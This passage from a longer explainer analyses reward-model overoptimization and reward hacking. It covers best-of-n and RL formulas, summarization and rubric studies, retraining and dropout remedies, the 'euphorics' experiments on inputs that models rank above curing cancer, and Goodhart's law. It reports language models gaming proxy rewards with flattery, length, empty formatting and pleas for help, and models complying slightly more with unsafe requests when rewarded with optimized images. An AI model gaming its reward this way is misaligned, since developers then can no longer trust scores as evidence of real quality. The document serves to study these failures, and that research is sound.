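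A rubric's larger limitation is that it can miss how the reward model scores text absent from the preference pairs. *What's In My Human Feedback?* distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If no pair contains gibberish, a rubric could reproduce every choice in the dataset without showing that some gibberish outscores every good answer. Searching for the highest-scoring inputs can find such gibberish, and scoring every token revealed the low rewards for "homosexuals" without anyone having to suspect them first. But neither method shows how much inaccuracy a confident tone can offset in the score of an ordinary answer, which is the kind of trade-off a rubric can describe.

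Some responses fall between ordinary ones and gibberish. They are readable but slightly longer, more flattering or more confident than any in the comparisons. A rubric may indicate which of these changes raise the reward, but not the point at which people would stop agreeing with the reward. A language model in training is likely to produce such responses well before it produces gibberish, and the quality of its responses can start to fall at that stage while the reward is still rising.

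## Language models trained against a reward model

Developers who optimize a language model against a reward model rarely reach the highest-scoring response. They usually use one of two methods to move towards it, and response quality can rise and then fall along the way.

### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The language model itself doesn't change, but the responses that survive the selection have a different distribution from its ordinary ones. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the KL divergence between the two distributions:

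KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, and the formula assumes that no two responses tie. To derive it, let u be the share of the model's ordinary responses that score below a given one. For an ordinary response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n responses ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-n responses, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

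Best-of-n sampling gives a divergence of 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 5.91 nats at n = 1,000, so a hundred times as many samples add only 4.5 nats. No response becomes more than n times as probable as it was. If the model writes a certain piece of gibberish once in 10³⁰ responses, best-of-1,000 sampling will practically never find it, however high its reward.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Over thousands of steps, this can make a response vastly more probable than it was. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the reward:

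r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of response y, π(y|x) is the probability after training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a response that has become 100 times as probable loses 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46. The average penalty over the trained model's responses is β times the KL divergence from the original model.

The distribution with the highest penalized reward is the original one multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, the same reweighting that turned class 0 clams into class 1 clams. As β shrinks, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from settling on a single kind of response and to keep its responses close to the text that the reward model was trained on.

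### Summaries judged by people

Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Hired labelers compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned from their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the language models to increase the reward. Optimization helped at first. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the posts' own writers 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the writers' summaries, the figure was 43%.

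To test the effect of stronger optimization, the researchers trained several models against an earlier version of the reward model, using different penalty strengths. People liked the summaries more after light optimization, but as optimization increased, their approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 summaries, using either reward models or ROUGE, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

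A reward model can also become less reliable on the outputs it helped to produce. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labelers on 70% of pairs of summaries from an imitating model of the same size, but on only 62% of pairs from the optimized version. Labelers also agreed with one another less often on the optimized summaries (60% compared with 71%), probably because pairs of good summaries are harder to rank, and this may explain part of the drop.

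### Measuring the rise and fall

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called its score the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured the gold reward throughout.

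They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The clam example shows why this is a natural scale: doubling the average score from 8 to 16 quadrupled the divergence from 4 to 16 nats, so the score rose in proportion to d. The proxy rewards also rose roughly in proportion to d, but the gold rewards followed curves that bend downwards:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

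The original model's reward is set to 0, and the constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, still predicted the gold reward well when tested up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the original model.

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward curve is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where its height is a²/(4b). Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The gold reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats or about 150 samples. It returns to 0 at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. Best-of-n sampling can therefore overoptimize, but the number of samples needed limits how far it goes.

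For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b. It reaches 0 at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward equals b·d. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 0.9 at about 20 nats, and the gain falls to 0 by 148 nats. Training can cover this distance without drawing millions of samples per prompt.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so their curves peaked later and higher. In the best-of-n formula, halving b without changing a doubles both the peak's height and its distance from the original model. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for all sizes of reward model and fit the differences with b alone.

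More data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Repeating the same comparisons four times during training did not change the gold reward, but using four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially.

Two other results are more surprising. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, although a larger model might be expected to exploit the proxy faster. The KL penalty also did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence. It only made training converge closer to the original model, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

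KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it for the same gain. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Random errors in the proxy don't necessarily explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent bell-curve noise with a quarter of the gold reward's variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.8 points of gold reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the proxy may continue to reward length after longer answers stop being better.

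An imperfect proxy need not produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change how responses are ranked, so best-of-n sampling does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimization selects.

### Evidence from 2026

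Developers now also use rubrics directly as rewards, scoring each response by the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marks as met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on medical questions with about 30 criteria each. Every 20 steps, they tested it on 1,000 separate medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. They graded the same responses with both GPT-4o mini, which also supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that served as the gold standard.

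The gold score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The reward on the training questions averaged 98% for medicine and 95% for science over the last 200 steps, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen no problem.

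Claude's judgments can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the judge would shift the whole gold curve up or down without bending it. Errors that change as the responses change could bend it, so they checked individual criteria. At the end of the medical run, the training judge accepted 41.5% of criteria that the gold judge rejected, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. The disagreement therefore comes mostly from the weaker training judge being too lenient.

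Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the irregular effect of data. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. They first proved a limit in a simplified setting where the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

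gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. When K is the smaller quantity, the limit grows with the square root of K. The reweighted clams reach this limit exactly, since their scores have σ = √8 and a divergence of 4 nats gives a limit of √8 × √8 = 8. The other quantity comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest, so the best anyone can do is choose the best suitable response among those 2M.

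If p is 1, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises this second limit by only 38%. In the experiments, formulas with the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted clearly better than formulas in which the gain grows with M or its square root. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a smaller K wastes some of the available gain and a larger one risks overoptimization. Real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones, which the simplified setting largely ignores. The good fit is therefore evidence for the trend, but not for the assumption behind it.

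### What over-optimized text looks like

Gao and colleagues give a sample of best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy had only 12 million parameters. Some of the results were:

| Samples | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
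| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, but selecting from more samples replaced it with fluent explanations of the wrong things. A developer who looked only for gibberish would miss this problem. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so a rising gold reward doesn't prove that answers are getting better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't capture differences between the gold reward and what people want. The gold reward follows a smoother curve when averaged over many questions than it does for this one.

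Reinforcement learning can go much further. One of Stiennon and colleagues' reference summaries describes a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics. The over-optimized version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and includes a complaint about the effect on his fitness. Another over-optimized summary contains the phrase "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Many of the summaries share a template of a stubborn person, a string of question marks, swearing and a final plea such as "pls halp". They are long and badly written, but they still convey the gist of each post.

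Some of these oddities exaggerate errors that the reward model also makes on ordinary summaries. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the version with the question about two thirds of the time. It also favored longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version 64% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. When the improvement made the summary longer, the rates were close (87% and 89%).

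The template's pleas for help and its length are therefore faithful in the sense used for images, meaning they show properties that also affect the reward on ordinary text. The match is not perfect, since the strange summaries came from training against an earlier reward model of the same size. The misspelling "postponees" looks more like a quirk that training found outside the reward model's data, and it gives little idea of how the model ranks normal summaries.

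Over-optimized text can also be orderly. Late in Yang and colleagues' runs, responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but contained little information. On science questions, every late response reached the maximum length. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list length, flattery and formatting among the traits that optimization commonly amplifies. They suggest that optimization amplifies these traits because a model can produce them more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

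A reward with known contents makes it easier to judge how well such text reflects the reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions using a handwritten score. It gave citations a weight of 1.0, legal jargon 0.7 and length 0.3, after adjusting each for how much it normally varies. The score did not reward correct answers. It rose steadily during training, while accuracy on new questions fell from 50% to 7%.

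Only 11% of the model's responses still contained a properly formatted answer, down from 90%. Responses had grown from an average of 107 words to 193 and ran into a fixed length limit, which cut off the final line where the answer belonged. Of the roughly 35 responses that did contain a properly formatted answer, 66% were correct, so the model may not have become worse at law.

Length changed the most of the three features relative to its spread, although it had the smallest weight. Someone who read only the trained model's responses could conclude that the score mainly rewarded length, much as the clam with the impossibly thick shell suggested that only thickness mattered. The responses show which features raise the score, but the amount of each feature also depends on how easily the model can produce more of it.

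### Fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the optimized model's own responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k rounds of this, on the assumption that a and b stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up:

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Under these assumptions, each round repeats the original rise, so after k rounds the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. They expected this to hold only up to some number of rounds.

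*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a small language model, even smaller proxy reward models and a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. The proxies became more robust and the gold reward rose, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Starting each round from the original language model was reliable but limited how far optimization could go, while models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. A small amount of overoptimization remained after four rounds in every version tested.

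In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update only a small part of the reward model at each step, because full retraining takes a lot of compute. They also give the reward model access to the language model's internal activations, which change as training proceeds. On a standard test of conversation, this raised the language model's win rate against a reference model by 5 to 8 percentage points. The method needs no new human labels, because it forms pairs from the responses that the reward model already scores highest and lowest. The pairs therefore can't reveal that a top-scoring response is bad.

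### Ensembles and withheld criteria

An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. If three models score a response at 5.0, 1.2 and 0.9, the average is 2.4, but a cautious developer can use the minimum, 0.9, so that a response needs a high score from every model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles using a gold reward model like Gao and colleagues'. Wolf and colleagues describe that paper's gains from simple averaging as limited and its more cautious combinations as promising. In their own experiments, ensembles of the reward models from successive rounds also left some overoptimization.

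An ensemble of reward models does not protect against an error that all its members share. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on, so reward models built on the same language model may well share errors.

Yang and colleagues tried a method for rubrics that needs less compute, which they call rubric dropout. At each training step they ignored a random share of the criteria, dropping the same ones for all 16 responses to a prompt so that the rewards remained comparable. A response that opens with a neat list to satisfy "well-organized" then gets no reward for the list at steps where that criterion is dropped, while a response that is good in many ways loses little.

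Withholding about half of the criteria left the peak gold score almost unchanged but reduced the decline that followed. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Its gold score over the last 200 steps averaged 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without. The benefit was smaller on medical questions, where the averages were 30.1% and 28.2%. The advantage persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data, so dropout did more than delay the same collapse by a few hundred steps. However, nearly all of these comparisons use a single run per setting, and withholding half of the medical criteria made no difference for the smallest model.

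Withholding too many criteria can hurt performance. At a 60% dropout rate, the medical score averaged 27.7%, slightly worse than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same trick and each has a 50% chance of being withheld, at least one is still there to reward it 75% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and withholding them together raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score by a further 1.5 points on science and 0.8 on medicine.

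## Inputs a model says it prefers most

A reward model's scores reflect the preferences of the people whose choices trained it. Researchers can also ask a language model about its own preferences, turn the answers into a score and search for the input that maximizes it. Richard Ren, Kunyang Li and colleagues did this in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026). The optimized text describes a cosy, peaceful scene. The optimized images look like noise to people, but the models describe them as kittens, smiling faces or gardens.

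### From forced choices to a utility scale

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) used generated transcripts of many kinds of conversation, including creative work, clerical chores and users in distress. The researchers put two transcripts into a model's context, labelled as if the model had taken part in them, and asked "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" They allowed only the answers A and B. They collected choices like this from 56 models, and also asked about images and audio clips.

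To turn the choices into numbers, they fitted a Thurstonian model. It gives each experience a bell curve of possible values, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and treats each choice as if the language model drew one value from each curve and picked the higher:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose helping with a poem has a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and formatting a table has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 1, and the square root of the summed variances is also 1, so the model should choose the poem Φ(1) = 84% of the time.

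The means are the utilities. As with the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, only the gaps between them affect the choices, so these comparisons can't show which experiences are good and which are bad. The researchers used a separate technique to find a zero point. On the resulting scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro's utilities were +2.30 for conversations in which users reflect on something good in their lives, +0.70 for coding and −0.33 for tedious tasks. Attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules scored −1.63, lower than conversations with a user in crisis (−1.34).

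The choices were fairly consistent, and more so in larger models. The researchers also asked models to rate how happy each experience had made them, from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the utilities, so the two measures are far from interchangeable. As a third measure, the researchers gave models a tool to end a conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations with low utilities, though this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others.

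### A cosy afternoon and a screen of static

Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find passages of text that a model strongly prefers in a hypothetical comparison. They call these passages euphorics. The one for Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, describes sunlight through leaves, children laughing nearby, fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea, then ends with a string of words such as "grateful", "safe" and "loved". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, models preferred descriptions like this to curing cancer. In what the Center calls "contrived settings", they also chose the optimized text over saving a human life.

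For images, the researchers used gradient ascent on the pixels. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, describes the search on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a version of the model that accepts images. The search started from random noise and ran for 500 steps. The image's utility began at about −2, passed that of the best ordinary image near step 75 and levelled off at about +4.5. The final image was still a 256-by-256 square of fine noise.

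The researchers then had the model rank 30 images together with 644 short descriptions of events. The optimized images ranked above 97% to 100% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". When asked what the images showed, models mentioned baby pandas, hearts, a woman holding a laughing baby, and a Buddha in a garden with deer and butterflies.

The model's answers had no consequences, so these rankings don't show that it would give up a cure for cancer to see a picture. The comparison with the cosy text is also uneven, because "Cancer is cured" is three words long while the optimized passage contains dozens of pleasant details. A model that responded to the number of pleasant words would choose the longer passage regardless of any preference about cancer. A fairer comparison would use an equally long and warm description of patients going home cured.

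Kindness and good news raised utilities in ordinary conversations too, so the passage probably exaggerates something that also affects everyday choices. But it doesn't show that coding scores above tedious tasks, or that attempts to trick the model score lowest.

The text and image searches differed too much to show that models have understandable preferences in words and alien ones in pixels. The Center for AI Safety describes the optimized passages as interpretable text, and reinforcement learning normally starts from a language model that already writes fluently, which would favor readable text. The image search started from noise and adjusted the pixels directly. The researchers also optimized soft prompts, which are embeddings that need not match any real words. It would be fairer to compare those with the images, or to compare the cosy passage with images from a search through an image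 generator.

### Liked content or exploited pixels

The images may reveal what the model prefers. People like kittens, babies and gardens, so a model trained on human writing could plausibly rate them highly. Alternatively, the search may have found pixels that exploit the model's vision system or the format of the question, much as fooling images exploit a classifier.

Both readings could be partly right. A vision-language model converts an image into embeddings, which its language model processes along with the text. The noise might produce embeddings similar to those of a kitten photograph, and the language model might favour them because it favours kittens. In that case the pixels exploit the vision system, but the high score reflects an ordinary preference. The model's description of the image would reveal that preference better than the image does.

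*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that an image optimized for one model had little or no effect on another, which fits this account. The walk-through suggests that the images depend on patterns of judgement specific to each model. But the failure to transfer could also come entirely from the vision stage, since two models that both rate kittens highly may need different noise to produce kitten-like embeddings. Testing the optimized text on other models would reveal more about shared preferences, because any language model can process the same words.

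However, this account doesn't easily explain why the noise scored higher than any ordinary image in the comparison. If it only stood in for a kitten photograph, it should score about as high as one. The noise may combine many features the model prefers that rarely appear together in a photograph, as the gull chick's striped rod combined redness, thinness and contrast. Or it may push the model directly towards a favourable answer, with the kitten descriptions as a side effect. A model pushed towards cheerful words would probably also describe static cheerfully, so the descriptions alone can't show which explanation is right.

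One check would be to draw what the model describes. If an ordinary collage of kittens, pandas and rainbows also reached about +4.5, the descriptions would account for the score. If it scored far lower, much of the utility would come from something the descriptions leave out.

The search could also find an image that exploits the question format. Language models sometimes choose an option because of its position, and swapping A and B can reverse the choice. Averaging over both orders cancels a simple preference for the letter A, but it would not cancel the effect of an image that acted like a written instruction to choose it in either position. Such an image is conceivable, since the optimized pixels in *SKILL.PNG* improved a model's travel planning more than written instructions did.

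### The measures that nobody optimized

Ren and colleagues respond to the charge of exploitation by pointing to effects that the search did not target. Ren told Fortune that the search optimized only the choice between A and B (Gioino, 2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*). After seeing an optimized image, models also rated their happiness higher, at 6.5 out of 7, up from 5.3, and their open-ended writing became more positive. The Center for AI Safety takes this as evidence that the measures reflect a shared underlying property.

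The shift rules out the narrowest kind of exploit, in which an image only makes the model more likely to print a particular letter. Such an image would not be expected to change a rating on a 1-to-7 scale or the tone of a poem. The rise of 1.2 points is also large, since a rating that starts at 5.3 can rise by at most 1.7.

The shift doesn't distinguish between the broader readings, because each predicts it. If the image's embeddings resemble those of kittens, the model would be expected to write more cheerfully, whether or not it finds the image especially appealing. An image that worked like the instruction "you are very happy" would raise the rating and the tone along with the choice. The rating is also similar to the measure that the search optimized, since both concern how happy an experience made the model. The reported gain in the AI Wellbeing Index adds even less, because the index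 relies on the same wellbeing measures as the rest of the study. The index, which measures the share of test conversations that don't score as clearly negative, rose from 79.3% to 96.3% with the images.

General confusion is an unlikely explanation, because the images caused no meaningful drop in scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions. But an exploit aimed at expressions of happiness would not lower those scores either.

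In a repeated-choice experiment, researchers gave a model four options that looked alike. One led to images optimized to be liked, one to better-liked ordinary images, one to less-liked ordinary images, and one to images optimized to be disliked. After trying each option once, the model could choose freely, and it saw an image from the chosen group each time. Over 100 rounds, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B chose the images optimized to be liked 61% of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78% and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82%, compared with 25% for random choice. The models had to learn which option led to which images, so an effect on the answer to one fixed question is not enough to explain their choices.

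This pattern supports the claim that the images affect choices in a task they weren't optimized for. Gioino makes a stronger claim, describing the pattern as a human-like level of addiction. But a model might return to one option only because it kept describing that option's images as adorable kittens. In another experiment, models complied with unsafe requests most often when the reward was an optimized image, but the effect was usually under 10 percentage points and mostly under 5.

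To help separate the readings, researchers could optimize a control image to make a model describe kittens, with no reference to preferences or happiness. If that image raised choices, ratings and tone as much as the euphorics do, perceived content would be enough to explain all three effects.

### Preferences, role-play and felt states

Even if the images reveal real preferences, those preferences need not involve anything like pleasure. Williams examines the study's evidence for functional valence, meaning internal states that play the same causal role as pleasant and unpleasant feelings, whether or not the model is conscious of them. Ren and colleagues do not claim that current models are conscious, but they write of "functional pleasure and pain".

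Williams accepts that the models' choices are systematic and that researchers can predict them from internal activations. In twelve open models, a simple linear readout predicted choices with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% achieved by the fitted utilities. But a system can aim for an outcome, or judge it good, without enjoying it. A cool-headed chess player, for example, may track who is winning and feel very little. A model might also have learned what a helpful assistant would say about its feelings and be acting that part. Williams notes that asking which experience made a model happier presupposes that it can be happy, which may prompt the role-play.

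The tool for ending conversations has the same ambiguity. A model that has learned which requests are inappropriate could end those conversations and report feeling sad because of that judgement. Williams would like researchers to keep the conversation fixed, change the activations along the direction that predicts utility, and see whether the model ends the conversation. Williams also objects that the study gave models no matching way to seek more of a good experience. The repeated-choice experiment comes close, since the models kept returning to the optimized images, but it can't distinguish pleasure from a preference for the images, which would produce the same choices.

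This criticism limits how much the self-reports and the tone of the responses can add to the evidence. Someone acting a happy character would choose the happy option, report a high rating and write cheerfully, so role-play would also make these measures agree. Williams suggests looking for effects that are less obviously part of the performance. People and other animals in a good mood tend to interpret ambiguous situations more favourably, and mood also affects what they remember and notice. The study did not test for such effects.

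The philosopher Jeff Sebo raised the same issue, telling Gioino it was unclear whether the models were expressing actual feelings or playing a character. The researchers acknowledge that training may have taught models to sound grateful or distressed. Ren replied that models also show traits that, as far as Ren knows, no laboratory trains into them, such as preferring less money now to more money later. Such traits show that human-like behaviour can arise without deliberate training, but a model could learn both impatience and expressions of joy from human text.

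*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) defends this kind of measurement against earlier sceptics. The researchers ask whether several measures agree and whether the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. A third test applies only to models that researchers have fine-tuned. When they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, the model showed more frustration on several measures and broke rules more often. The euphoric images do fairly well on the first two tests, given the shifts in rating and tone and the repeated-choice results.

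Passing these tests would not answer Williams, because Jhaveri and colleagues define functional welfare by behaviour and make no claim about feelings. Their definition also fits the images poorly. It covers welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals, and a square of noise doesn't bring a model closer to any goal it had before. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* warns that an intervention can improve every sign of welfare and still damage a model's ability to register failure. Researchers could check the euphorics for this by giving a model a task it is failing, showing it an optimized image and asking whether its answer is correct.

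## When a maximizing input is faithful

The table compares the nine cases, using one main experiment for each. The last column gives evidence other than the number that the search maximized.

| Case | What was maximized | Search space | Prior | What came out | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clam classifier | Score for the second species | Clams within 2.01 cm of the class 0 average | None | A normal length with an impossibly thick shell | Exact calculation shows that length matters just as much |
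| Image network | Activation of a unit | Pixels | Random shifts, adjusted colours and frequencies | Fur, eyes, curves | People predicted activations with 82% accuracy, compared with 92% using photographs |
| Fooling images | Confidence in a class | Generated patterns | None | Stripes, repeated fragments | Two copies of one network were both highly confident in only 6% of the images |
| Robust image network | Activation of a unit | Pixels | None on the image | Stripes, red limbs | The most activating photographs contained the same features |
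| Mouse neurons | Predicted firing | Grey images | Blurring | Corners, checkerboards | 114 of 150 real neurons responded more than to the best natural patch |
| Language model features | Activation of a feature | Text | A language model writes it | Fluent, concentrated examples | Descriptions based on them matched 38% of new activating passages, compared with 71% using ordinary text |
| Reward models | Reward for a one-token answer | Every token | None | "LOVE", "freedom" | Rankings agreed only modestly with people's |
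| Trained language model | Reward for a summary | The model's responses | KL penalty | Pleas for help, misspellings | People's approval rose, then fell |
| Stated preferences | Utility fitted to choices | Pixels | None | Noise that models describe as kittens | Ratings and tone also rose, but other models barely responded |

How natural a maximizing input looks is a poor guide to whether it is faithful. The images for mouse neurons looked odd, but real neurons responded strongly to them. The over-optimized summaries were readable, but people disliked them. Using a prior doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, and an input can be faithful without one. The summaries came from training with a KL penalty, which acts as a prior, while the robust network's images came from a search with no prior on the image, and photographs support what those images show. Four other conditions explain the results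 better.

### Conditions for faithfulness

A search that stays near ordinary inputs can't push one feature far beyond its normal range. Distance from ordinary inputs can make a maximizing input misleading even when the score is correct. The clam classifier scored even the impossible clam correctly, and maximizing its score revealed both features once a prior kept the search near real clams.

It also matters whether training covered extreme inputs. After training on misleading examples of noise, Hein and colleagues' ReLU classifiers became much less confident about noise, but not about every kind of unfamiliar photograph. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between cases, because only the training changed.

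The third condition is that the response peaks within the search space. Some macaque face cells don't meet it. Their firing was still rising at the most extreme cartoon faces, so the edge of the search space determined the maximizing input. Widening the search space is a simple test, because only a maximum at the edge will move. When Yang and colleagues trained on science questions, every response late in training reached the maximum length, which looks like a maximum at the edge.

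Finally, a score's errors must not grow faster than the property it tracks. In the same science run, the gold score fell while the training reward stayed high. This can happen even when the search stays close to ordinary inputs, as when "a tornado" scored higher than "a sponge" among 100 answers that an unchanged language model wrote to Gao and colleagues' riddle.

The nine cases differ in too many ways for the table to show how much each condition matters. The conditions also overlap, because inputs far from ordinary ones usually lie outside the training data too.

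### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Economists and AI researchers know this problem as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its connection with a goal. Here, the measure is the score, and the goal is whatever a high score should indicate, such as a dog in the picture or a good summary.

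Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest are unlikely to be the best. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches inputs where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The measure may rely on a simplified relationship that fits only the observed range, or the relationship itself may change. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Fooling images and high-scoring gibberish are the clearest cases. The impossible clam is another, because a high score indicates a typical clam of the second species only among real clams. *Embedded Agency*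 likens the difference between these first two effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure, or something connected to it, in a way that doesn't improve the goal. For example, a teacher can raise a pupil's grade without teaching the pupil anything. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar when they added "What should I do?" to summaries, and the reward model often scored the edited summaries higher. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Optimization then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to look much like the regressional one in their experiments.

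Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues did not expect this effect in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak to use such strategies. The closest example among the nine cases is a person who alters a network so that its visualizations mislead researchers. A language model that fills its answers with headings somewhat resembles the cobra breeders, but reinforcement learning can produce those headings without the model planning them.

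The online commentary *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes two of these categories, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second criticism has some merit, since selecting tall players still produces a better team than choosing at random. Random errors may only waste effort, or they may eventually undo the gains, depending on how often very large errors occur.

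### Light and heavy tails

Suppose a score s is the sum of a true value v and an independent error x, both from a standard normal distribution. Given the score, the probability of each possible value is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(s − v)²/2) = exp(−(v − s/2)²) · exp(−s²/4)

The last factor doesn't depend on v, so the expected value is s/2. A score of 6 implies an expected value of 3 and an expected error of 3. The score overstates the value, but a higher score still means a higher expected value.

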